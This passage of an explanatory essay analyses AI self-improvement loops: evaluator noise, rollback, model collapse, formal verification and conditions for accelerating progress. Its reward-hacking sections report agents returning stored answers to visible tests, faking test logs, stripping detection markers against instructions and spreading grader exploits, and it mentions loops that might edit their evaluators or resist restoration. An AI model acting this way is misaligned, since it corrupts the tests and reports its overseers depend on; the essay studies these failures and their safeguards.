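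The better the proposer, the less accurate the test has to be. If 140 of the 700 proposals were good, the loop could keep almost a quarter of the bad ones and still make progress. If more than half were good, it could keep them all without testing. An excellent test can also make up for a crude proposer. Even well-tuned random search on the bowl fails about 73 per cent of the time, but it works because its test is exact.

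The break-even rate also falls as the loop runs. Once the easy improvements have gone, perhaps only two proposals in 700 are good, and to break even the test can accept no more than 0.3 per cent of the bad ones. A test that worked well at the start could let the program get slowly worse later, while every accepted change still appeared to help.

### What an accurate test takes

Small improvements are hard to tell from noise. Suppose the changes in the example affect a program's speed, and repeated timings of the same version typically vary by 2 per cent. The difference between one timing of the old version and one of the new then typically varies by 2.8 per cent, much more than the 0.5 per cent effect of a change. A loop that keeps whatever looks faster will keep 57 per cent of the good changes and 43 per cent of the bad ones. After 700 proposals, the program would run at about 24 per cent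 of its original speed, even though the loop had tested every change.

Averaging reduces the noise. With m timings of each version, the difference typically varies by

2% × √(2/m)

Reducing the false acceptance rate to 1 per cent takes about 175 timings of each version. If the improvements were half as large, it would take four times as many. These timings are quick for a routine that sorts a list in a millisecond. But if each timing were a five-minute training run with equally noisy results, 175 runs would take nearly 15 hours. Testing 700 candidates that way would take over a year on a single chip.

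A loop can save much of this work by testing every candidate a few times, discarding the clear failures and retesting the rest. Two independent tests that each let through 10 per cent of bad changes let through only 1 per cent together. (Retesting does not help if the test measures the wrong thing, because the second test then makes the same mistake as the first.)

A loop can also detect small losses more easily by checking several changes together. Ten changes that each reduce speed by 0.5 per cent reduce it by nearly 5 per cent in total, and a loss about ten times as large takes about a hundredth as many timings to detect. The loop can therefore compare its current version with one saved ten changes ago and go back to the old one if it was better. Schmidhuber's early self-modifying systems made periodic checks of this kind.

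Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent recovered from a large drop in score because the loop could return to the agent's best version. The Darwin Gödel Machine made little or no progress without its archive of earlier agents.

### Evolution has no saved copy

Natural selection cannot go back to an earlier version either. If every surviving copy of a useful gene picks up a harmful mutation, the original is lost. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a sequence.

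Suppose the best sequence in a population has L sites and reproduces s times as fast as its competitors. Copying gets each site wrong with probability u, so a copy is exact with probability

(1 − u)ᴸ ≈ exp(−uL)

This is LeCun's formula with sites in place of steps, but selection now works against the losses. Each generation, the best sequence gains a factor of s from faster reproduction and keeps only a fraction exp(−uL) of that gain as exact copies. It survives if s × exp(−uL) is greater than 1, or

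u < ln(s)/L

This limit is the *error threshold*. (The calculation ignores the rare mutations that happen to restore the best sequence.)

For a sequence of 10,000 sites that reproduces twice as fast as its competitors, the threshold is 0.69/10,000, or about one error per 14,400 sites. At one error per 20,000 sites, 61 per cent of copies are exact. Twice 0.61 is more than 1, so the best sequence survives and settles at about 21 per cent of the population. At one error per 10,000 sites, only 37 per cent of copies are exact. Despite its faster reproduction, the best sequence's share shrinks by at least a quarter every generation until it disappears.

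The permitted error rate grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's reproductive advantage. If the sequence reproduced 20 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the permitted error rate would rise only about fourfold. Length matters much more, because a sequence ten times as long can tolerate only a tenth of the error rate.

A software loop with an archive has no such threshold, because a computer can store the best version exactly, however many errors the proposer makes in the copies. A very bad proposer will waste most of its trials, but it cannot destroy the version it started from. So evolution's need for accurate copying is a poor guide to how reliable a software proposer has to be. A population of AI agents that kept rewriting one another without saving earlier versions would be much more like Eigen's sequences.

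### Damage that rollback does not repair

Going back works best when a change does its harm at once, but some harm appears only later. For example, an agent might change how it summarises its notes and leave out a detail that matters fifty rounds afterwards. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents fail on long tasks, describes how an early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong assumption, stays in an agent's working files. Later steps reuse it as if it were correct, so the results can be consistent but wrong. The agents then tend to fix the resulting errors instead of rechecking the original assumption.

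Saved versions make such a fault easier to find. If the damage is somewhere in the last thousand changes, the loop can test the version halfway back, see which half contains the fault and repeat. This takes about ten tests, provided the saved versions still run and someone has a test that shows the damage. Undoing the change is harder because everything the loop has built since may depend on it, so going back could mean losing up to a thousand rounds of progress.

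Training each model on the previous model's output can also do damage that is hard to see at first. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that quality falls over successive generations and that rare cases disappear first. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program estimates a bell curve from 60 random numbers, draws 60 new numbers from its estimate, and repeats. The usual estimate of the variance, a measure of how widely the numbers are spread, is slightly too low, so each round multiplies the variance by 59/60 on average. A single round removes less than 2 per cent, which is too little to notice in a sample of 60, but after about 41 rounds half the variance has gone. Mixing in real data every round slows the loss.

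Anthropic has a similar worry about models' goals. It warns that rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions) could compound as they build their successors. If the behaviour is rare enough, ordinary tests may never trigger it, so each successor could pass them.

Changes can also interact. A loop that tests one change at a time always tests it together with everything it has already kept, which catches many conflicts. Loops that test changes in parallel and then combine them have less protection. Suppose the 20 good changes in the example all passed separate tests. They form 190 pairs, and if 1 per cent of pairs conflict, the combined program will contain about two conflicts. If each conflict lowers performance by 10 per cent, the program ends up about 10 per cent worse than it started. Testing the combined version would reveal the problem,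 but finding a compatible subset takes more tests.

Some tests are too expensive to repeat. A laboratory can time a small program 175 times, but it will not train a leading model 175 times to find out whether a new design is 0.5 per cent better. It has to rely on smaller experiments, whose results may not hold at full scale, or on changes with effects large enough to show in one or two runs. Tests on robots have the same problem. A more capable controller is most useful in these cases, because if most of its proposals are good, an occasional false acceptance matters much less.

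Finally, a loop may be unable to go back at all. It might delete its archive, alter its own evaluator, or take an irreversible action in the outside world. A version with changed goals might resist attempts to restore the old one, which was a large part of MIRI's concern. The simplest precaution is to keep the archive and the evaluator where the loop cannot edit them, as Lenat did with part of Eurisko's code and Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

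Demanding near-certainty still makes sense for irreversible changes, but there may be far fewer of them than MIRI's billion. If only ten of a loop's billion changes are irreversible, a risk of one in a thousand on each of them keeps the total risk at about 1 per cent, though it is difficult to recognise those ten beforehand.

### Proof as a test

Formal proof used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a few weeks.

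The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since the number of inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Claude had to prove that the compiled test program would exit normally for every one of those inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 of these test programs. A small, trusted part of the proof system Rocq checked each proof, so Claude's mistakes along the way did not matter as long as the checker caught them.

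The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, far more than a person could reasonably read. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes similar work, in which language models guided by human experts worked on a machine-checked proof of a complete program for x86 processors. These are much more widely used than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's project.

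Proofs make one part of a self-improvement loop's evaluator much more reliable. In the sorting example, a proof could replace the check that every list comes out in order. It would cover all lists up to a given size instead of a thousand samples, and it would almost eliminate false acceptances on that point. The loop would still need to time the new routine to find out whether it was faster. Likewise, a proof can establish that rewritten training code computes the same result as the old code. But a new network design is supposed to compute something different, and the loop needs experiments to find out whether it learns better.

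Even for the properties it covers, a proof is only as good as the statement it proves. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order", so a specification for sorting must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty increasingly lies in writing the right specification and modelling the system correctly. They work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026) makes much the same point in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved. Readers also have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker, and a mistake in any of these could invalidate every proof that relies on it.

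Anthropic's proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET notes that they don't cover faults from several threads running at once, code loaded while the program runs, or misbehaving hardware. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the exceptions were known edge cases. The proof alone could not have shown this agreement, because the description itself could have differed from real Python.

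The code around a verified component can also fail. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of experience with verified cryptography, large verified components stayed free of bugs, but faults repeatedly appeared in the unverified code that connected them to other software. Developers and users often found these faults through manual review and ordinary testing.

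## What happens when the test rewards the wrong thing?

A self-improvement loop can make progress with a proposer that is wrong 97 per cent of the time, but only if its evaluator favours the changes people want. Most evaluators measure a substitute for that. The developers of a coding agent, for example, want good software but measure how many of a few dozen tasks the agent solves. The loop can raise that number without improving the software.

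### Lucky candidates

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high because of luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose four versions of an agent can each solve half of all tasks, and a loop tests each version on its own random sample of 16. Chance typically moves each score by about 12.5 points. On average, the best of the four scores will be about 13 points too high, so the chosen agent will score about 63 per cent despite being no better than the others. With 256 tasks each, the excess falls to about 3 points.

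Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far a loop's score exceeds its accuracy on new questions, using Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

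The error matters most when few real improvements are left. Hu and Tang restarted the loop from instructions that already worked well, with four runs of each kind.

| Task | Questions used for choosing | Reported gain (points) | Gain on unused questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Classifying questions | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Classifying bank customers' queries | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
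| Classifying bank customers' queries | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help over whole runs. In the main experiments, requiring a statistically significant win reduced real improvement on the question task by about 7 and 12 points. This may be because a version that scores well by luck keeps its inflated score, and later versions have to beat that score on the same questions, which makes even the simple rule strict. An easy precaution is to test the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. These loops changed only instructions, so the figures may differ for agents that rewrite code.

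### Gaps between score and goal

A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if a candidate can score well without doing the job. The sorting loop from the first section times every candidate on the same thousand lists. A program that stored the thousand sorted lists and looked up the answers would pass the order check and might well be the fastest, but it could not sort any other list. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

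Random mutation would almost never produce such a program, but a stronger search might. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) links this to Goodhart's law, where a measure may seem to follow the goal closely until strong optimisation breaks the connection.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that produced almost exactly this kind of program. Agents were given 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system. They could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real one, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. A later version recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none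 of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, although an unfinished program with no exploit can produce the same gap. Among the worst cases, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

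Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Adding combined tests to the visible ones cut the average gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so a more capable proposer is better at building the real program, though it is also better at finding any exploit that exists.

### Faked evidence

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some of the system's agents faked logs showing that their code had passed tests they had never run. The logs stayed in the text that the model was working from, so it later treated the code as tested. The fake logs could not raise an agent's benchmark score, because the loop ran its own tests.

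Zhang and colleagues then had the loop try to fix the problem and scored the results. Markers recorded each real use of a tool, and a detector looked for those markers in text the model had made up. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, against its instructions, but it still invented test results. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with changes that did reduce the problem.

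The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents and found that the agents hacked more often when they could see it. But the detector depended on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. A loop therefore has to protect both its evaluator and the evidence the evaluator uses. In this case the archive recorded every change, which made the missing markers easy to find.

### Accepted cheats spread

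A false acceptance can also make later proposals worse, because in many loops the proposer sees earlier work and its scores. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents, each a separate language model session. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. They had instructions not to treat test inputs specially and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

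Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed the tests, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting cheats didn't fully solve the problem. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In this kind of setting, a rejected cheat can still do harm if it stays in the archive, perhaps because it shows later agents a method that passes the test. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where no work was labelled. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

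Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Early warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. When the record contained one cheater and no accepted label, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they saw no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

The problems made cheating unusually tempting, since no program could pass without it, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent started a new problem with only the previous agent's notes.

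A cheat can also start and spread without anyone planting it. The technology site tbreak summarises a September 2026 case study in which AI agents wrote mathematical proofs and shared a library. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the library and helped the group clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected but could not stop it.

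### When every candidate passes

Even a fair test becomes less useful as candidates improve. Distinguishing an agent that solves 60 per cent of tasks from one that solves 40 per cent takes about 50 tasks per agent. Distinguishing 99 per cent from 98 takes about 1,200, although the better agent makes half as many mistakes. If both agents pass everything, the score can't separate them. The loop then chooses more or less at random and may keep changes that damage abilities the test doesn't cover.

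Rewarding the wrong thing is one reason loops level off. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents partway through its run on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Such a plateau could wrongly suggest that there is nothing left to improve. Nearly all of Zhao and colleagues' agents, for example, did very well on the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely.

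### Training on a model's own output

Training a model on its own output can fail for the same reason. Training rewards a new model for matching its data. If the previous model produced those data, the score measures how well the new model matches the old one rather than the world, and the old model's mistakes count as correct. This explains *model collapse*, the gradual loss of quality that Shumailov and colleagues found.

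Much depends on whether the new data replace the real data or are added to them. Suppose a program estimates an average from n real measurements, generates n artificial ones around its estimate, and repeats. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurements. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a new random error with variance σ²/n, so after k rounds the variance is

k × σ²/n

If the program keeps all the data, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the total in round k, and its error moves the estimate only 1/k as far. The variance is then

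(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds 1.65 × σ²/n. After 100 rounds, replacing the data makes the typical error ten times as large as it was with the real data alone. Keeping everything makes it at most 28 per cent larger.

Real models are more complicated, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported a similar contrast in 2024. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) summarises evidence that collapse is strongest when artificial data gradually replace real data, and that mixing in real data each round can limit it. Keeping the real data may not prevent collapse entirely. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the result also depends on how good the first model was, how much of the data is real and how the dataset grows.

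Recent work concentrates on checking artificial data before using it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked output worked much better than unchecked output and sometimes better than a complete human-written dataset. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes another safeguard, which is to accumulate verified examples and train the original model on them in every round, so that one round's model does not pass its faults directly to the next.

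Checking can also cause model collapse if the checker is too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that selecting data by a narrow standard removes the variety that later rounds need. For example, a checker that approved only one style of correct answer would gradually remove the others.

AlphaGo Zero became far stronger by training entirely on its own games, which worked because the rules of Go determined who won each one. Formal proof checkers provide the same kind of outside information for mathematics. Training a model on its own output therefore need not be harmful, provided that something other than the model corrects its mistakes.

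### Changing the evaluator during the run

Hidden tests exposed the fake compiler and the false gains in Hu and Tang's loops. But they stay independent only while nobody uses them to guide the search. If developers keep adjusting a loop until its hidden score rises, they are selecting on that score too. A fixed hidden test can also become too easy.

Iacob and colleagues, a group led from the University of Cambridge, proposed a different approach in June 2026. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine by improving the evaluators along with the agents. (The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.)

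In one experiment, the archive contained AIs that wrote scientific papers and AIs that reviewed them. During each stage, the same reviewer judged every writer, so the writers' scores were comparable. The loop also produced new reviewers and tested them on papers that people had already accepted or rejected. If a new reviewer did better on those papers than the current one, the loop replaced the current one at the end of the stage. It then deleted the old reviewer's scores, because they reflected a different standard.

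Rescoring old work could become very expensive, so the stages get longer as the run goes on. If each replacement comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, rescoring everything each time adds at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + B < 2B

evaluations to a run of B.

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of papers by the new method's writer, compared with 21.8 per cent by a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer with about the same search effort. The four reviewers' individual acceptance rates for the new writer ranged from 2 to 81 per cent. No human reviewers saw the papers, so the result shows that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not that it got better at science.

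Reviewers can themselves be biased. The reviewer evolved without the Red Queen method accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The Red Queen method countered this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate.

The coding result is easier to interpret because the final check used real tests. An evolving code reviewer guided the search alongside those tests, and the best agent solved 82.1 per cent of unseen DeepSWE tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent without the reviewer. On olympiad proofs, the method's best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system. But the hand-built system earned full marks more often, and its average was slightly higher than the agent's when the method's own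 grader was excluded from the grading panel.

The human judgements stop the evaluators from drifting, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation can reflect only what those judgements already measure, unless researchers add other goals. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, describes the work as preliminary and says longer runs are needed to find out how far it can go.

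### Does a good evaluator need an intelligent controller?

Building a good evaluator often takes intelligence. Zhao and colleagues had to understand how features should work together before they could write hidden tests. The Red Queen method needed people's decisions about papers and grades for proofs. A crude search could improve a test only if it already had some way to recognise a better test.

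But an evaluator can be intelligent without being the kind of planner Yudkowsky had in mind. It doesn't have to understand the system's design, think of changes or predict their effects. People can sometimes build it once and leave it unchanged, as with the rules of Go. The Red Queen method also uses a fixed comparison to replace its evaluators, with no plan for how they should develop.

Recognising a bad change can also be easier than avoiding one. In Vaid's reviewer experiment, the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, even though the workers used the same model and a third of them cheated after seeing one. A model that is unreliable at proposing changes may therefore still be useful for judging them.

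How intelligent the evaluator must be depends on the goal. One careful test may be enough for a sorting routine. A loop meant to improve scientific research would need new tests whenever its agents learned to pass the old ones without doing better research. If only people could write those tests, their pace would limit how fast the loop could safely run. A more intelligent planner would not remove that limit unless it understood what the tests were supposed to measure, because otherwise it would only get better at raising the wrong score.

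## When does a loop speed up instead of levelling off?

A loop's speed depends on how much it gains from each cycle and how many cycles it completes in a year. A developer can test a change to an agent's scaffold in minutes, whereas a leading language model takes months to train. Suppose a scaffold loop runs a test every ten minutes, and one test in a hundred finds a change that makes the agent 1 per cent better. In a year it would run about 52,600 tests and find 526 such changes, which together would make the agent nearly 190 times as good. A company that releases two models a year, each twice as good as the last, would end the year with a model only four times as good.

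Real scaffold loops run out of good changes long before that, and then need a new model with new abilities for the scaffold to bring out. Over several years, the fast scaffold loop therefore depends on the slower loop of developing new models.

Faster research shortens only part of the slow cycle. If a new model takes two months of research, three of training and one of testing, making the research ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 6 months to 4.2. The company could instead keep the six-month cycle and put the extra research into a better model. Either way, progress speeds up, but it keeps accelerating only if each better model boosts the next round of research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

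### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turn this requirement into a formula. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same capability. (By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) Research effort, R, combines the work of people, the work of AI models and the computing power used for experiments. Leaving out a constant, a simple version of their model is

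yearly gain in A = A^φ × R^λ

When research effort rises by 1 per cent, the yearly gain rises by λ per cent. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress, and it is low if each discovery leaves only harder ones to find.

Better algorithms also increase research effort, because they produce more capable models and those models do more research. Let γ be the percentage rise in capability when A rises by 1 per cent, and β the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1 per cent. A rise of 1 per cent in A then raises the yearly gain by φ per cent directly and by λβγ per cent through the models. A's growth rate is the yearly gain divided by A, so it increases if the gain rises by a larger percentage than A does:

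φ + λβγ > 1

As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as

λ/(1 − φ) × β × γ > 1

The fraction is the return to research, the percentage by which A eventually rises after a permanent 1 per cent rise in research effort. The condition multiplies this return by how strongly research effort responds to capability and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Growth is exponential if the product is exactly 1, but if it is below 1, growth slows unless people keep adding staff or chips.

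### The 15 per cent threshold

When A grows steadily, research effort R must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so the return to research can be estimated by dividing A's growth rate by R's. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their scale, capability's response to efficiency is about 6.5, so each extra point on the index takes about 15 per cent more efficiency (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). They estimated this figure from the relationship between models' training computation and their scores, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. With these values, the condition becomes

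1 × β × 6.5 > 1, so β > 0.15

One extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. With a return of 1, that raises efficiency by 15 per cent, which produces another point, and the process repeats. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, before AI clearly sped up programmers' work. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

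A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. At 9 per cent, one extra point eventually leads to another 0.59 points, those lead to 0.34, and so on, for a total of about 2.4. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, the feedback therefore makes steady progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. But progress would still slow down if staff and chips stopped growing.

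The estimates are too rough to show which side of the threshold AI companies are on. In a note published by METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. If research effort were still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

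The 9 per cent figure could easily be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having all employees work at four times their normal speed. Even if it was, research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, four times the labour only doubles research effort, which works out to about 4 per cent per point. The figure could also be too low, because it is an average since early 2025 and the condition depends on the effect of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

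### Where the controller's intelligence matters

The condition doesn't require an intelligent controller. A brilliant team that never uses the models it builds has a β of zero, so its progress will slow as ideas get harder to find. Metz and colleagues' learned optimisers improved at an accelerating rate for part of their run under a fixed selection rule, because better optimisers were also better at training optimisers.

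The controller's intelligence can still affect the numbers in the condition. If only an intelligent model can take over some parts of research, people will still have to do those parts when the controller is simpler, and β will stay low. A better controller can also make every cycle more productive without changing the feedback. If a new team is ten times as productive as the old one, progress may become much faster, but it will still slow down later if the product of the three factors is below 1.

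### Harder ideas and scarce chips

Most industries have needed more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. If φ were 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate by about 29 per cent with constant research effort. Feedback from AI can speed up progress only if it more than offsets this decline.

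More AI researchers may also help little without more chips for their experiments. If a company can run only 100 experiments a month and already has 100 good ideas, extra researchers can only help it choose better experiments or learn more from each one. As AI labour becomes plentiful while experiments stay scarce, β falls, so a loop could speed up for a while and then level off.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, which they express as the elasticity of substitution, σ. They used 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could examine how the companies changed their mix of the two. In their simpler model, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the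 price of computing power raises computing power per employee by σ per cent.

That model gave σ = 2.58. With a value above 1, extra AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and an explosion is possible if φ + λ is greater than 1. The other model counts experiments nearly as large as the company's largest models. These experiments have become more expensive even though computing power has become cheaper, because the largest models have grown so much. It gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all. An explosion would then require φ to be greater than 1, in which case human researchers could have produced one without AI.

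The two results conflict mainly because nobody knows how large useful experiments have to be. The data are also weak. The companies' research computing is not public, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of their training computing. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

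Small experiments help if their results hold at full size. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is good enough, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size experiment. But this gain happens only once. To avoid the bottleneck permanently, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the final model.

The computing power available for training can also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm gives no benefit until developers have enough chips to use it, so even perfect automated researchers would soon have to wait for more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips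 stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

More capable AI also brings in revenue, which can pay for more chips. This feedback could keep progress accelerating after a loop with a fixed supply of chips would have slowed. But it is likely to be slower than software feedback, because companies have to build data centres and find the power to run them. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

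### Gains that do not spread

A loop can rapidly improve one part of a system while another part limits the system's overall progress. If AI can improve only one of two training stages that use equal amounts of computing power, Amdahl's law implies that overall efficiency can never double.

Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. The training code in Anthropic's speed test started much further from the limit. In both cases a loop can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, where progress accelerates until the easy parts can't be improved much further.

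Gains in AI research may also fail to spread to other work. A model could become far better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at running a business or judging a scientific theory. The acceleration condition depends only on the abilities that help improve AI, so these could accelerate while most other abilities did not.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. It found no similar change on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, although there were too few early results to be confident. The loop could still accelerate if programming and mathematics are enough for AI research, but if research also needs abilities that are hard to test, slower progress in those abilities may hold it back.

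### Many copies of one researcher

Adding more AI agents has diminishing returns if they tend to have the same ideas. Suppose there are 100 plausible ideas for improving a model, and each agent picks one at random. A hundred agents will try about 63 different ideas between them, and 300 will try about 95. The next thousand agents can add only about five more.

In Interconnects, Lambert argues that a similar effect will prevent a data centre of 10,000 AI workers from doing anywhere near 10,000 times as much useful research. He calls this "lossy self-improvement", in which AI contributes more and more to its own development but a growing share of the extra effort is wasted. These losses reduce the return to research in the acceleration condition. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

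Lambert's argument depends on how similar the agents are. Developers can make them less alike by giving them different instructions, earlier results or models, and an archive can stop them from repeating failed experiments. A more capable model may also think of ideas that no number of weaker ones would find. His argument is therefore stronger against running more copies of today's models than against improving the models themselves. He doubts that better models will remove the limits soon, because people still have to divide computing power between competing projects and, as he sees it, supply the research taste.

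He also notes that lowering a model's prediction error, as autoresearch does, doesn't always make the model more useful. During his PhD, many researchers expected automated searches for network designs and settings to transform the field, but they never changed how he worked. Language models can change far more than those searches could, so the precedent is weak evidence of how far they will go.

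### Delays and losses between models

An improvement feeds back only after it reaches the next model, and some improvements never do. An AI agent may find a better training method that fails at full scale, conflicts with another change or waits months for review. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes these losses in a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

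reproduction number = χ × a/h

Here a is the boost that better AI could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives the whole development process, and h is how quickly research gets harder. If a is twice as large as h but only 40 per cent of the boost survives, χa/h is 0.8 and the effect of each improvement fades. If more than 50 per cent survived, the effects would grow. A company could raise χ by testing and combining AI-written changes more efficiently, even if the AI stayed the same.

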